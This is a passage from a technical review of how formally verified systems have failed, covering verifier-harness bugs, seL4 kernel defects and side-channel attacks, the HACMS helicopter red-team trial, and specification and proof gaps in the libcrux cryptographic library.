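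If Z3 crashed, Dafny printed one message reporting zero errors, since the crashed solver had found none, and another reporting that the solver had died. NuBuild looked for the error count first and never read the second message, so it recorded a success and built the program. With Z3 crashing, NuBuild would accept any program, including one that asserted "false".

Fonseca and colleagues noticed this fault because IronFleet's distribution contained a 64-bit copy of Z3 with 32-bit libraries, so Z3 could not start. The fault would have been harder to spot if Z3 had crashed on only one file, which could have happened if NuBuild had spread its work over many machines and one had run short of memory. The developers accepted a patch that makes NuBuild look for the crash message first.

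A similar bug affected anyone who interrupted Dafny on Linux or macOS. Boogie mishandled the interruption, and Dafny reported that the files had verified, though in this case it did not build the program.

Z3 made no logical mistake in either case. Checker errors can therefore come from any program that starts the checker or reports its answer, not just the small kernel that people usually inspect. Fonseca and colleagues recommend designing these programs to report failure whenever anything unexpected happens. They also suggest running the verifier on incorrect programs before each important build to check that it rejects them.

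### Is zero protocol bugs impressive?

For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at one year of confirmed bug reports for four unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of 555 serious bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. Mature systems with many users still had protocol bugs, while months of searching had found none in the verified prototypes.

"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" argues that a proof adds redundancy, much as translation validation does for seL4. A proved property can fail only if the code contains a mistake and an error in the specification or verifier hides it.

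The 12 protocol bugs were about 2% of the total. Another 230 were in storage on individual machines and 160 were in management tools. The verified prototypes lacked much of this functionality. Judging by these reports, verifying only the protocol would have prevented few of the bugs, although a protocol bug may do more damage than one in a management tool.

Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals directly. The unverified systems were larger and users had reported most of their bugs, whereas researchers searched the prototypes for bugs. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, argued that the right comparison is with systems checked by other techniques for the same cost. The audit doesn't allow that comparison, so it supports the claim that the proofs worked where they applied,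 but not that they were the best use of the developers' time.

The sample was also small, with 16 bugs in three research prototypes. Fonseca and colleagues concentrated on the systems' own code and specifications and excluded bugs in the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware. The proportion of bugs at the interfaces therefore partly reflects where they looked. This criticism applies less to the absence of protocol bugs, because they looked for those too.

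### Testing what the proof assumes

Fonseca and colleagues turned their methods into a toolkit called PK, which detects 13 of the 16 bugs. It leaves the verified code alone. For Verdi, they wrote three small programs that call the shim directly and check whether it meets the verified code's assumptions. The programs test whether messages arrive intact, both between servers and between clients and servers, and whether the log survives a crash. A fuzzer disturbs the network and disk while they run, and time limits catch servers that hang.

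The PK toolkit misses the stack overflow, the wrong check in Chapar's example and the interrupted verifier. Its makers built it with these 16 bugs in mind, so its score of 13 is not an estimate of how many new bugs it would find in another system.

PK tests specifications by inserting bugs into a verified program. It disables pieces of the code, for example by removing a statement or changing a condition, and runs the verifier again. If the verifier still accepts the program, a person has to decide whether the disabled code was unnecessary or the specification fails to require something that code does.

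For IronFleet, a tester had to tell the tool which functions to change. To disable the duplicate check in a way that still passed verification, the tool needed an average of 18 attempts for one function, 377 for another and 8,015 for a third. Most random changes failed because IronFleet's protocol layer and implementation both describe its behaviour and have to match.

### Later searches

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reversed this method by changing the specification instead of the program. Suppose a specification allows a request to raise a counter by any amount, while the program always raises it by one. If a tool changes "any amount" to "exactly one", the original proof may still hold. The developer then knows that the program's behavior is more precise than the specification requires, and that a worse program might also pass verification.

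Specifications are usually shorter than programs, so there are fewer changes to try. The tool can also discard changes that only make a specification more permissive, since the old proof would still pass. Of the 61 changes that survived all the checks, Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 to be false alarms.

They found ten specification bugs in six verified systems. Changing the specifications led them to two of the bugs, a simpler check for results that a specification does not fully restrict led to five, and handwritten test cases led to three. In Amazon's verified encryption library, for instance, the specification of `Encrypt` would have accepted a function that always returned a single zero byte, though the library's actual code appeared to be correct.

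In QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them are malicious, two errors in the specification hid each other. The specification made the attacker too weak by preventing it from passing on certain signed approvals it had received, and too strong by letting it use approvals from honest computers that it had never received. When Goldweber and colleagues corrected only the first error, the safety proof failed, and they could construct an attack that succeeded in the model.

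Two specification bugs out of 16 may therefore understate how common such errors are. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, a blog post announced by Ilya Sergey, also suggests this. It reports that testing specifications on many generated inputs flagged around 10% of the human-written ones in widely cited benchmarks as incomplete.

*Finding Bugs in File Systems with an Extensible Fuzzing Framework* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2020) reports failures in two file systems with proofs of crash safety, FSCQ and Yxv6. A crash-safe file system keeps data it has confirmed as saved, even if the power fails. In Yxv6, renaming an empty directory to the name of a full one made the full one disappear after a crash. The developers traced this bug and another to unverified code connecting the file system to Linux.

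One of the FSCQ failures occurred when a program mixed two ways of writing data, a combination the proof did not cover. The other concerned `fdatasync`, a command that saves a file's contents to disk. The test required the data to be there after a crash, but FSCQ's specification also allowed an empty file. Kim and colleagues had interpreted the Linux manual differently from FSCQ's developers.

MIT's lecture notes on the audit, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, add that FSCQ's shim once called the wrong function among those generated from its proof. The notes recommend placing the boundary between verified and unverified code where the interface is narrow and the assumptions are simple. They point out that unverified systems probably have shim-layer bugs too.

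## How seL4 has held up in deployment and against hardware attacks

Developers have used seL4 in working products for over a decade, whereas the distributed systems in Fonseca's audit were research prototypes. According to the seL4 project, nobody has found a functional correctness or integrity defect in the kernel's verified code since the team finished the proof in July 2009. Over the same period, people found defects in mature configurations that have no proof, such as the multicore kernel and the one that uses Intel's virtualisation extensions.

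Heiser (2026) gives a rule of thumb of 1–3 bugs per 1,000 lines for ordinary software. At that rate, seL4's 10,000 verified lines would contain 10 to 30 bugs. The project runs hundreds of tests on every code change, so more than 15 years of testing and use would very likely have exposed at least one of them.

### What would count as a defect

The seL4 project keeps this record itself and decides how to classify each bug. Outsiders can partly check its decisions because the code, proofs and release notes are public.

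A functional correctness defect would mean that verified C code does something the formal specification forbids. The proof rules this out if its assumptions hold, so the record is mostly evidence that the prover and the team's model of C are sound. It is much weaker evidence that a verified kernel never fails.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes a bug in how the kernel clears memory before reusing it. On some Arm platforms, the zeros reached only an intermediate cache and not main memory, so a program that bypassed the cache could still read the old contents. The developers wrote that this broke functional correctness in the sense that the memory might not yet be clear. The theorem still held because the formal model has no caches, so a zero takes effect as soon as the kernel writes it.

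The record also leaves out disagreements between the specification and the manual. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) points out that nobody has proved that the specification matches the manual. In 2025, for example, the developers tightened the checks in a call that sets a thread's scheduling parameters, because the kernel had been more lenient than its reference manual. Code like this can pass its proof if the formal specification is equally lenient.

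### Two ways to halt the kernel

Version 13.0.0 also fixed two bugs that allowed a user program to halt the whole system.

The first involved an instruction that discards the cached copy of some memory without saving it. Discarding unsaved changes alters what later reads return, so 64-bit Arm processors require write permission for this instruction, but seL4 did not. If a program with read-only access to a page asked the kernel to discard the cached copy, the kernel issued the instruction, the processor raised a fault inside the kernel, and the kernel halted. Zupancic (2024) explained on the project's mailing list that seL4 was "more permissive than the actual hardware".

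This bug affected 64-bit Arm kernels without hypervisor support, from version 5.0.0 onwards. These kernels had not been verified, but a proof might not have caught the bug. The seL4 proofs assume that cache operations are correct, so the cache instruction cannot fault in the model.

A similar bug two years later supports this. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a crash on 32-bit Arm. A program could map a page of memory, remove the page table that the mapping depended on, and keep its capability, the token that gave it rights over the page. If the program then requested a cache operation on the page, the kernel ran the instruction without checking whether the page was still mapped. The instruction faulted and the system crashed. Every earlier version had this bug, which the Foundation rated critical. It explained that verified kernels were also affected because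 the proofs assume that cache maintenance is correct.

The other bug in version 13.0.0 involved virtual CPUs, the kernel objects that let a guest operating system run as if it had its own processor. A virtual CPU normally belongs to a thread. When a program sent an interrupt to a virtual CPU that had no thread, the multicore Arm kernel still tried to look up which core the thread was on. It followed a null pointer and so read from an address near zero.

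Usually nothing is mapped at that address and the kernel halts. Zupancic also worked through the rare case where memory is mapped there. If the kernel reads a valid core number, no harm follows. If the number is too large, the kernel writes a single 1 beyond the end of an array and then waits forever. An attacker who controlled the memory near address zero and got very lucky might take over the system that way. Zupancic advised builders to do this analysis for their own systems.

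This bug got through because there was no proof for multicore kernels. Zupancic thought verification would have found it, which is plausible because a refinement proof has to show that every pointer the kernel follows leads to a real object. Later proofs have caught other bugs in neighbouring code. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025), Ryan Barry was proving integrity for 64-bit Arm when he found that the kernel could undo changes to a virtual CPU's timer. Alison Felizzi independently found the same bug.

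The table lists these two bugs with the other serious ones from the three releases.

| Fixed in | What could happen | Verified configurations affected | What let it through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Discarding the cached copy of a read-only page halts 64-bit Arm kernels | No | Cache operations assumed correct, and no proof for this configuration |
| 2024 | An interrupt to a virtual CPU without a thread halts multicore Arm kernels | No | No multicore proof |
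| 2025 | Creating or deleting virtual CPUs in certain orders crashes Intel kernels | No | No proof for Intel virtualisation |
| 2026 | A cache operation on an unmapped page crashes 32-bit Arm kernels | Yes | Cache operations assumed correct |
| 2026 | One guest system overwrites another's copy of a processor register | Yes | Context switching assumed correct |
| 2026 | A guest and its virtual machine monitor run their own code inside Intel kernels | No | No proof for Intel virtualisation |

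The register in the fifth row, PAR_EL1, holds the result of an address lookup. The kernel did not save and restore it when switching between guests, much as the ARMv6 kernel had failed to clear a piece of processor state in 2012. This caused a limited loss of integrity under a verified kernel, but the project can still report no integrity defects in verified code because the switching code is not verified. Someone choosing a kernel may care more that verified configurations have crashed and corrupted a register.

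Still, the worst bug in the table, which gave an attacker full control, was in a configuration without a proof. Most of these bugs also required capabilities that ordinary components in simple, static seL4 systems don't have.

The developers have since looked harder at the code outside the proofs, and an audit of it led to version 17.0.0, released later in 2026. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, they thank the AI company Anthropic for reporting some of the problems. More bug reports from unproved code can therefore be expected for a while, and they may be due more to the closer search than to the kernel getting worse.

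### Attacking a helicopter

Under its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, the US defence research agency DARPA paid professionals to break into vehicles. In 2013 this "red team" attacked the Unmanned Little Bird, a Boeing helicopter that can fly itself, which was still running its original software. According to *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the team gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere they liked.

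The helicopter has a flight computer and a mission computer, which communicates with the ground station and handles the camera. The mission computer originally ran one large program on Linux. Boeing's engineers first moved this program unchanged into a virtual machine on seL4, which added no security by itself. They then split it into parts that could exchange data only through a few fixed channels. The camera software stayed in a Linux virtual machine, but the engineers replaced the ground-station link, the encryption and the mission manager with separate components written in Ivory, a language that prevents many programming errors.

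In February 2017 the helicopter flew with a safety pilot on board while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. The red team had all the code and documentation, could access all external communication, and started with full control of the camera's virtual machine. They compromised some subsystems but could not affect the aircraft's safe operation, and the pilot never touched the controls.

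The isolation between components held. The attackers could send false data from the camera's virtual machine to the mission manager, which checked what it received, but they couldn't reach any other component's memory. The network component was ordinary C code and might well have had bugs, but an attacker who took it over could only inject or alter packets, which would not pass as commands without the encryption keys.

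seL4's integrity theorem predicts this result, and the test was fairly demanding because the attackers started inside the system. But it is hard to know how much of the success was due to the proof, because between 2013 and 2017 the engineers also changed the architecture and rewrote important components in a safer language. A helicopter with the same architecture and an unverified microkernel might also have withstood the attacks, but nobody tested one.

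The trial also can't show that no attack would work, because a red team can try only so many ideas in the time it has. In their security analysis of a quadcopter with a similar design, the developers excluded radio jamming, flooding of the radio link and broken cryptography. They acknowledged that they had no formal proof linking the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole vehicle. The exercise was useful partly because the red team might find assumptions that the developers had missed, which no proof could do.

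### Leaks that leave the proof intact

The HACMS attackers tried to influence the flight. An attacker who only wants to read a secret can use the processor itself. Spectre, one such attack, exploits code like this:

```
if (i < length)
  y = probe[64 * data[i]];
```

Suppose the attacker can choose `i` and picks a value beyond the end of `data`, where the memory holds a secret byte, say 83. The first line should prevent the read, but `length` may take a long time to arrive from main memory. Meanwhile, the processor predicts that the check will pass, as it did on previous calls, so it runs the second line early and loads position 64 × 83 of `probe` into the cache.

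When `length` arrives, the check fails. The processor throws away `y`, and its registers and main memory look as if the second line had never run. But the entry from `probe` is still in the cache. In the simplest version of the attack, the attacker can also read `probe`, so they time a read of each of the 256 possible entries. The read at 64 × 83 is fastest, which reveals that the secret is 83.

In Meltdown, a more direct attack, a program tries to read kernel memory without permission, and on affected processors later instructions can use the value before the permission check stops them. Those instructions leave a trace in the cache in the same way. On these processors, seL4's fixed mapping of physical memory could let a program read other programs' data.

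None of this contradicts the functional correctness proof. In the proof's model, the processor has no cache and finishes each instruction before starting the next, so the failed check stops the read. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 9.0.0 Release* (2018) added defences for Intel processors. The kernel could defend against Meltdown by leaving only a small part of itself mapped while user programs ran, and by default it used software changes to defend against Spectre.

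### Time protection

After the processor has discarded the result, Spectre still needs a way to get the secret out, such as a timing channel. In *Time Protection*, Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018) tried to remove these channels from an experimental version of seL4 by making the kernel stop programs from affecting each other's timing, as it already stops them from accessing each other's memory.

The kernel can partition a cache or flush it. Large caches place data according to its physical address, so the kernel can give two programs pages that map to different parts of the cache, called colours. A w-way set-associative cache of size S has S/(wP) colours, where P is the page size. The second-level cache on Ge's Arm board held 1 MiB with w = 16, which gives 16 colours with 4 KiB pages. The first-level data cache on the Intel machine held 32 KiB with w = 8, which gives only one colour. The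 kernel can't partition that cache, so it has to flush it when switching programs.

Partitioning memory was not enough, because the programs still shared the kernel. In one test, a sender made one of three system calls or did nothing, and a receiver measured how many cache entries the kernel had displaced. Ge and colleagues therefore gave each partition its own copy of the kernel. They also allowed only the current partition's interrupts, and made the kernel fetch the small amount of data that was still shared in a fixed way.

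Flushing created a new timing channel. A flush takes longer if the previous program has changed a lot of data, so the next program can learn something about the previous one from when it starts. To prevent this, the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed, 58.8 microseconds on the Intel machine, before starting the next program.

The researchers measured each channel by its mutual information, the average number of bits that a receiver learns from one symbol:

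M = Σ p(x) ∫ p(t | x) log₂( p(t | x) / p(t) ) dt

Here x is the symbol sent and t is the time measured. If timing doesn't depend on the symbol, p(t | x) equals p(t), so the logarithm is zero and M is zero. With four equally likely symbols, a perfect channel would carry 2 bits per symbol. The kernel channel carried 0.79 bits every 2 milliseconds, or 395 bits per second, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in under a second.

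Measurement noise makes M look slightly positive even for a closed channel. Ge and colleagues estimated this effect by shuffling the measured times among the symbols and recalculating M, repeating this 100 times. They counted a channel as closed if its M was no higher than the resulting noise limit, or was below about 1 millibit (a thousandth of a bit). The table gives some of their results in millibits.

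| Channel | Unprotected | With time protection | Noise limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared kernel, Intel | 790 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| First-level data cache, Intel | 4,000 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Branch history, Intel | 1,000 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Second-level cache, Intel | 2,700 | 50.5 | 3.7 |
| Second-level cache, Arm | 1,900 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Flushing time, Arm, measured while the receiver waits | 1,400 | 210 | 237.2 |

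The clear failure is the second-level cache on Intel. Ge and colleagues blamed the prefetcher, which loads data it predicts a program will need. Turning off the data prefetcher reduced the channel to 6.4 millibits, still above its noise limit of 4.1.

They counted the Arm flushing channel as closed because 210 is below 237.2. That is rather weak evidence, because with so much noise the test could not have distinguished a closed channel from one that leaks a fifth of a bit per symbol.

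They also reproduced a known attack on GnuPG, a widely used encryption program. Without cache partitioning, a spy program on another processor core could use the shared cache to see when GnuPG squared a number during decryption, and the gaps between squarings revealed the bits of the secret key. With partitioning, the spy program could no longer see any of GnuPG's activity.

The protection added little overhead. Switching between partitions on Intel took 30 microseconds instead of less than one, but this happens only once per time slice. With 10-millisecond slices, waiting out the fixed time reduced performance by about 0.7%. Partitioning the cache slowed most test programs by less than 2%. On Arm, messages between programs became 13–15% slower in a test of messaging alone.

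### Proofs about time and processors that allow them

Ge's measurements covered only the channels the researchers thought to test. *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) argued that a proof could exclude timing leaks as firmly as seL4's existing proofs exclude leaks through memory, provided the hardware meets a contract under which the kernel can partition or reset all the hidden processor state that affects timing.

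Such a proof doesn't require knowing how long anything takes. If the second program always starts at a fixed time, with hidden state that is the same whatever the first program did, its timings can't depend on the first program, whether a cache miss takes 10 cycles or 300.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) builds on seL4's existing confidentiality proofs, which use a scheduler that gives each partition fixed time slices in a fixed order. Ge's experimental 2018 kernel instead switched partitions whenever it selected a thread with a different kernel copy, so the 2023 paper does not simply prove Ge's design correct.

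Many processors do not offer what the contract needs. Ge's Intel machine had no instruction for emptying only the first-level caches, so the kernel read through a buffer as large as the data cache to push out the old contents. Whether this works depends on how the processor chooses which entry to replace, which Intel does not document. Sison reports that the group found it infeasible to verify a related technique, loading data into the cache in advance, without an accurate model of those choices. Manufacturers are unlikely to want to publish such a model.

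RISC-V is an open instruction set, so researchers could build the missing features themselves. In *fence.t.s*, Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (2024) gave OpenC910, a fast out-of-order RISC-V core, an instruction that clears timing-related state. They ran seL4 on it, partitioned the second-level cache, and used the new instruction at each switch. This eliminated the channels they measured through both first-level caches and the branch history. They tested these channels as examples, but designed the instruction to clear any timing-related state in the core.

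By 2026, another RISC-V platform, Cheshire, had an instruction that clears all state in the core and then waits until a set time. It also had a last-level cache that the kernel can divide into parts of different sizes and flush separately. Sison reports that such features have made it feasible to verify time protection, but the proof for seL4 was still unfinished. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), Sison announced that a change of approach had removed the main cause of damage to the kernel's existing proofs.

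No available version of seL4 has therefore been proven to prevent timing leaks on ordinary Arm or Intel computers yet. The project completed its confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026, but that proof doesn't cover timing.

### Flipped bits

Row-hammer attacks read some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. If a flipped bit changes a page-table entry, a program may gain access to memory that the kernel never gave it.

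The seL4 Foundation acknowledges this in its vulnerability policy and says it may be impossible to fix, because the proofs depend on memory that cannot be corrupted. If any bit could change at any time, the kernel could not rely on any of the 150 or more invariants that its proof uses, so the protection has to come from the memory hardware.

### The firmware objection

In May 2010, less than a year after the team completed the proof, Joanna Rutkowska argued that an attacker could go underneath a verified kernel. Rutkowska led the development of Qubes, an operating system that isolates programs in virtual machines. Rutkowska (2010), in *On Formally Verified Microkernels (and on attacking them)*, described an attack on a PC over the network:

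1. The attacker exploits a bug in the network card's own software.
2. They replace that software, known as firmware, so that their code survives a restart.
3. At the next start, the card attacks Intel's trusted boot mechanism, which is supposed to make sure that the right kernel loads.
4. The attacker takes control of the kernel, whether or not it has a proof.

Other researchers had demonstrated the first two steps, and Rutkowska's group had already broken Intel's mechanism. She argued that "we trust the hardware" excludes some attacks that need only software, though readers might think it excludes only attackers with physical access. A PC's chipset has hundreds of configuration registers, and she doubted that even Intel had a formal model of them.

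Gerwin Klein replied in the comments and agreed with most of this. He explained that the verified kernel was for small embedded devices, whose builders control the hardware and can use trusted boot. The PC version of seL4 had no proof at the time. Klein accepted that hardware behaviour the team had missed might still invalidate the proof on an embedded device, but wrote that "at least they would be bugs and not attacks". This seems too optimistic, since an attacker can use a hardware bug if software can trigger it. However, a device without a network card does avoid attacks that reflash one.

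Klein also denied that the team claimed to have proved security. Rutkowska quoted a sentence about "strong security guarantees" from the project's website, and the team changed it. Klein added, about a proof's assumptions, that "for security this is where you would attack".

Another commenter, who had briefly worked in the same research group as the seL4 team, called the objection a straw man because the attack works equally well against unverified kernels such as Xen, which Qubes used. That is a good reason not to prefer Xen on these grounds, but it doesn't answer Rutkowska's main point, which was about people who believed a verified kernel made a computer completely secure.

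She also suspected that verification might never catch up with new hardware. She asked for a verified microkernel that supported three features a PC needs: an IOMMU to restrict devices' access to memory, several processor cores, and power management. Klein replied that his group was researching all three. Sixteen years later, seL4's proofs still don't cover the IOMMU or multicore kernels, and the 2026 summit programme lists a clean model for IOMMU support as work in progress.

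Booting also remains outside the proofs. At the same summit, Daniel Schwyn of the company Neutrality proposed moving decisions about memory and other resources from the kernel's boot code to a separate program, which would run first and give the kernel a map of what it may use. This would separate verified from unverified code more cleanly and make it easier to state what the kernel needs at startup. But the kernel would have to trust the map, and firmware controlled by an attacker could still give it a false one.

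## Case reports from verified cryptography and AI-written verified code

The seL4 record covers one kernel over more than fifteen years, and the kernel's own developers keep it. Several recent reports, most of them by outsiders, cover younger verified systems, mostly cryptographic ones. AI agents wrote one of these systems, and AI tools helped find some of the reported bugs.

### Thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs

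libcrux is a cryptographic library in Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. It includes two algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers: ML-KEM, which lets two parties agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. The standards FIPS 203 and FIPS 204 define them. To verify the Rust code, its developers translate it with a tool called hax into F*, a proof language that leaves much of the reasoning to the Z3 solver. A related library, hpke-rs, encrypts messages to a recipient's public key.

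*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries. Nine were in unverified code, and Kobeissi places the other four inside the verified boundary, in specifications and proofs. The paper calls the company behind the libraries CE Labs, but an earlier version of a related post, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026), identifies it as Cryspen.

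One of the nine was a counter in hpke-rs. Encrypting several messages under one key is safe only if each message gets a different number, called a nonce, which hpke-rs derives from a running count. The standard limits the count to 2^96 − 1. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), the library checked for that limit but stored the count in 32 bits, which can't hold anything above 4,294,967,295, so the check could never trigger. When such a counter overflows, a Rust program built for debugging stops with an error, but in one built for release, the kind users run, the counter goes back to zero. Message number 4,294,967,297 would therefore reuse the nonce of the first message, and with the common cipher AES-GCM an attacker could then recover the key that protects messages from tampering. An application sending 1,000 messages a second would reach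 that message in about 50 days.

libcrux's ML-DSA code contained another check that could never trigger. Before accepting a signature, the verifier must confirm that the numbers in it are small enough. For the smallest version of ML-DSA, the standard requires them to be below 130,994. libcrux compared them with 262,066 because someone had doubled a constant. The signature format can't represent anything above 131,072. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) acknowledges that an honest signer never produces a signature with numbers from 130,994 to 131,072. However, a dishonest signer could make one that libcrux would accept and other libraries would reject. Cryspen fixed this in March 2026.

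### The byte-order bug in Signal's protocol

A third bug among the nine caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. It affected the app's post-quantum ratchet, the part of the protocol that keeps replacing keys so that a stolen key soon becomes useless.

Kobeissi describes the bug as a byte-order mismatch between libcrux's backends, which are versions of the same algorithm for different kinds of processor. A 16-bit number takes up two bytes, and a program may store either byte first. The number 258 is 1 × 256 + 2, so a program can store it as the bytes 1, 2 or 2, 1. If one routine writes 1, 2 and another reads those bytes in the opposite order, the second routine gets 513.

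Signal's protocol is unusually exposed to such a mismatch because it stops ML-KEM halfway through. An ML-KEM ciphertext has two parts, and a sender can compute the first before having the recipient's complete key. Signal's *The ML-KEM Braid Protocol* uses this property, so the program has to store its unfinished work until it can compute the second part. In Signal's *spqr-syft 0.85.3-beta.5* (2025), a repackaged copy of the ratchet code, the first call to libcrux returns the unfinished work as 2,080 bytes, which the program passes to the second call.

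A list of bytes doesn't record the order in which a backend wrote them. If another backend read them in a different order, it would get different numbers and compute the wrong ciphertext, and the sender and recipient would end up with different keys. A proof about the arithmetic would still be true, because the arithmetic is right for whatever numbers it receives. The test that comes with the ratchet code might not catch this, because it runs the whole exchange in one process and passes as long as the same backend writes and reads the bytes.

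Byte order has caused trouble around verified cryptography before. AlmaLinux distributes a 2024 patch to the remote-login program OpenSSH that replaces byte-order functions in the C code around libcrux with "versions that work". As in the distributed systems that Fonseca and colleagues audited, the problem arose where verified code exchanged data with something else.

### A specification with the wrong constant

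The four bugs inside the claimed boundary are of a different kind. The clearest concerns compression. ML-KEM works with numbers from 0 to 3,328 and shortens its ciphertexts by keeping only d bits of each. To decompress a d-bit value y, the recipient multiplies it by 3329/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. Computer division of whole numbers rounds down, so a program has to add half the divisor first:

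Decompress_d(y) = ⌊(3329·y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d⌋

libcrux's specification added 1664 whatever d was. That is the right constant for compression, which divides by 3329, and someone had apparently copied it from there. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* gives these examples:

| d | y | Correct result | Result in the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 832 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,665 | 2,496 |
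| 4 | 1 | 208 | 312 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Symbolic Software adds that the specification differs from the standard on every input for d = 1, 4, 5, 10 and 11. This is slightly overstated, because for d = 11 the two constants are 1,664 and 1,024, and the results differ for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

The Rust code used the correct formula, so no messages came out wrong. But then a proof that the Rust code matches the specification should have failed, as the incubator proof did when the two temperature limits could be swapped. There was no failure because the build system listed the relevant module as "admitted", which means F* accepts its claims without checking them.

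Unchecked proofs also hid two of the other three bugs. In one, the encryption specification added a polynomial in a transformed representation, similar to a Fourier transform, to polynomials in the ordinary representation. In the other, a lemma stated that certain 12-bit values, which can be as large as 4,095, always fit in one bit.

The last bug was in a description of Intel's vector instructions, which ML-DSA uses for speed. It defined the product of x and y as x · x, so 3 times 5 would be 9. The definition was hidden from the solver, which relied on unproved axioms describing ordinary multiplication. Symbolic Software concludes that the solver would accept incorrect code. That seems too strong, because a solver given only the axioms reasons about ordinary multiplication, and the contradiction becomes available only if some proof unfolds the definition. The file was still wrong, and F*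 could not have detected the error because it takes axioms as given.

### What "verified" meant

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied to the first findings on 12 February 2026 in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. Bhargavan agrees with much of the criticism and accepts that verified libraries have bugs, mostly in the unverified stubs and wrappers around them. Users of libcrux have to trust hax, F*, the Rust compiler and the system libraries, and parts of libcrux had no proof yet. Bhargavan also took the blame for an earlier bug in an unverified fallback routine for some ARM processors. GitLab's security advisory *GHSA-2cgv-28vr-rv6j* (2025) describes how the routine corrupted hashes and led to wrong keys and invalid signatures.

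But Bhargavan also wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Symbolic Software responded by publicly reporting the wrong constant, the missing transform and the false lemma.

None of the four bugs refutes the sentence if "verified code" means Rust code with a proof that F* has checked, because the Rust code was right in every case. But the sentence is hard to defend if the term covers everything that Cryspen told users was verified. The README in Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) included serialization, the packing of numbers into bytes, among the verified parts. A status file in the repository marked the serialization module with the false lemma as proved correct, but a comment in the module gave its status as "Lax", and the default build didn't check the proof.

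Bhargavan's own account of an older library, HACL*, also counts two specification errors among its bugs. By this standard, the wrong constant was a bug in libcrux. Bhargavan seems to be right about the running code and Kobeissi about the documentation, since a user who relied on the status file had no way to know that the proof had never been run by default.

Bhargavan and Symbolic Software also disagree about the facts. Bhargavan states that all the code in the repository must be reverified before anyone merges a proposed change. Symbolic Software searched the repository for the setting that makes F* check the slow modules, including the one with the false lemma, and found that no automated job turned it on. Both could be true only if "reverified" includes modules that F* admits without checking. Reading the logs of the automated checks could settle this.

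Kobeissi also competes with Cryspen. Kobeissi's consultancy, Symbolic Software (2026), sells security audits, has its own implementation of ML-KEM, and in May 2026 released hpke-ng, a rival to hpke-rs. The two companies were already on bad terms by then. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes and later merged the same fixes under the name of Cryspen's chief executive. Cryspen asks reviewers to report vulnerabilities privately and to be patient. The constant 1664 is still wrong, as anyone can check in the code. But the competition and the dispute are reasons to be more cautious about Kobeissi's judgements of severity and motive, and a couple of the technical claims go further than the evidence.

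The running code has done well in tests, including Kobeissi's. In a test suite that Symbolic Software (2026) published in March, libcrux passed 54 ML-KEM tests, with no failures and 24 tests skipped. Symbolic Software's own implementation got the same score. bshastry compared libcrux with other libraries on about 10 million generated inputs and found no differences. Tests like these can't find an error in a specification, because they only run the Rust code or its C translation.

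Kobeissi also compared libcrux with Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same five types of boundary failure in both. The projects differed in how systematically they documented the boundary, whether they ran the proofs automatically, and how clearly they told users what the proofs covered. These are also the main points of the complaint against Cryspen, and all of them are easier to fix than a missing proof. Cryspen has since changed some of its practices. Bhargavan announced a revision of the documentation, and Cryspen promises in its *Security Policy* to publish an advisory for every release with bug fixes from February 2026 onwards.

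### From Rust to F*

Even a fully checked F* proof is about the F* program that hax produced, while users run the Rust program. Users therefore have to trust the translation, as CompCert's users trust its unproved elaboration stage, but hax requires more trust. It makes 35 successive changes to a program, each removing a Rust feature that F* lacks, and nobody has proved that these changes preserve the program's meaning.

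Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Facade*, demonstrates the gaps with five small programs. Each compiles, passes ordinary tests and goes through hax without a warning.

| Program | Gap between Rust and F* | Did F* verify it fully? |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA signing | F* can't reason about what the retry loop does | No |
| ML-KEM reduction | F* assumes that overflow stops the program, but release builds carry on | Yes |
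| Ed25519 key preparation | A false assumption by the developer becomes an axiom | Yes |
| ML-KEM sampling | A loop with an early exit becomes an axiom | No |
| ChaCha20 encryption | F* has no definition of rotating bits | Yes |

The Ed25519 program mistakenly sets a bit of the secret key to 1 when the signature algorithm requires it to be 0. The next line uses hax's `assume!` command to state that the bit is 0. That line does nothing when the Rust program runs, but in F* it becomes an axiom, which contradicts the fact that the bit was just set to 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so F* accepts every later claim about the function, even false ones.

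The ChaCha20 program is correct, but the only fact F* has about rotation is that rotating a 32-bit number gives another 32-bit number. ChaCha20 rotates by 16, 12, 8 and 7 bits. F* would also verify a version that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6, which would be a different and weaker cipher.

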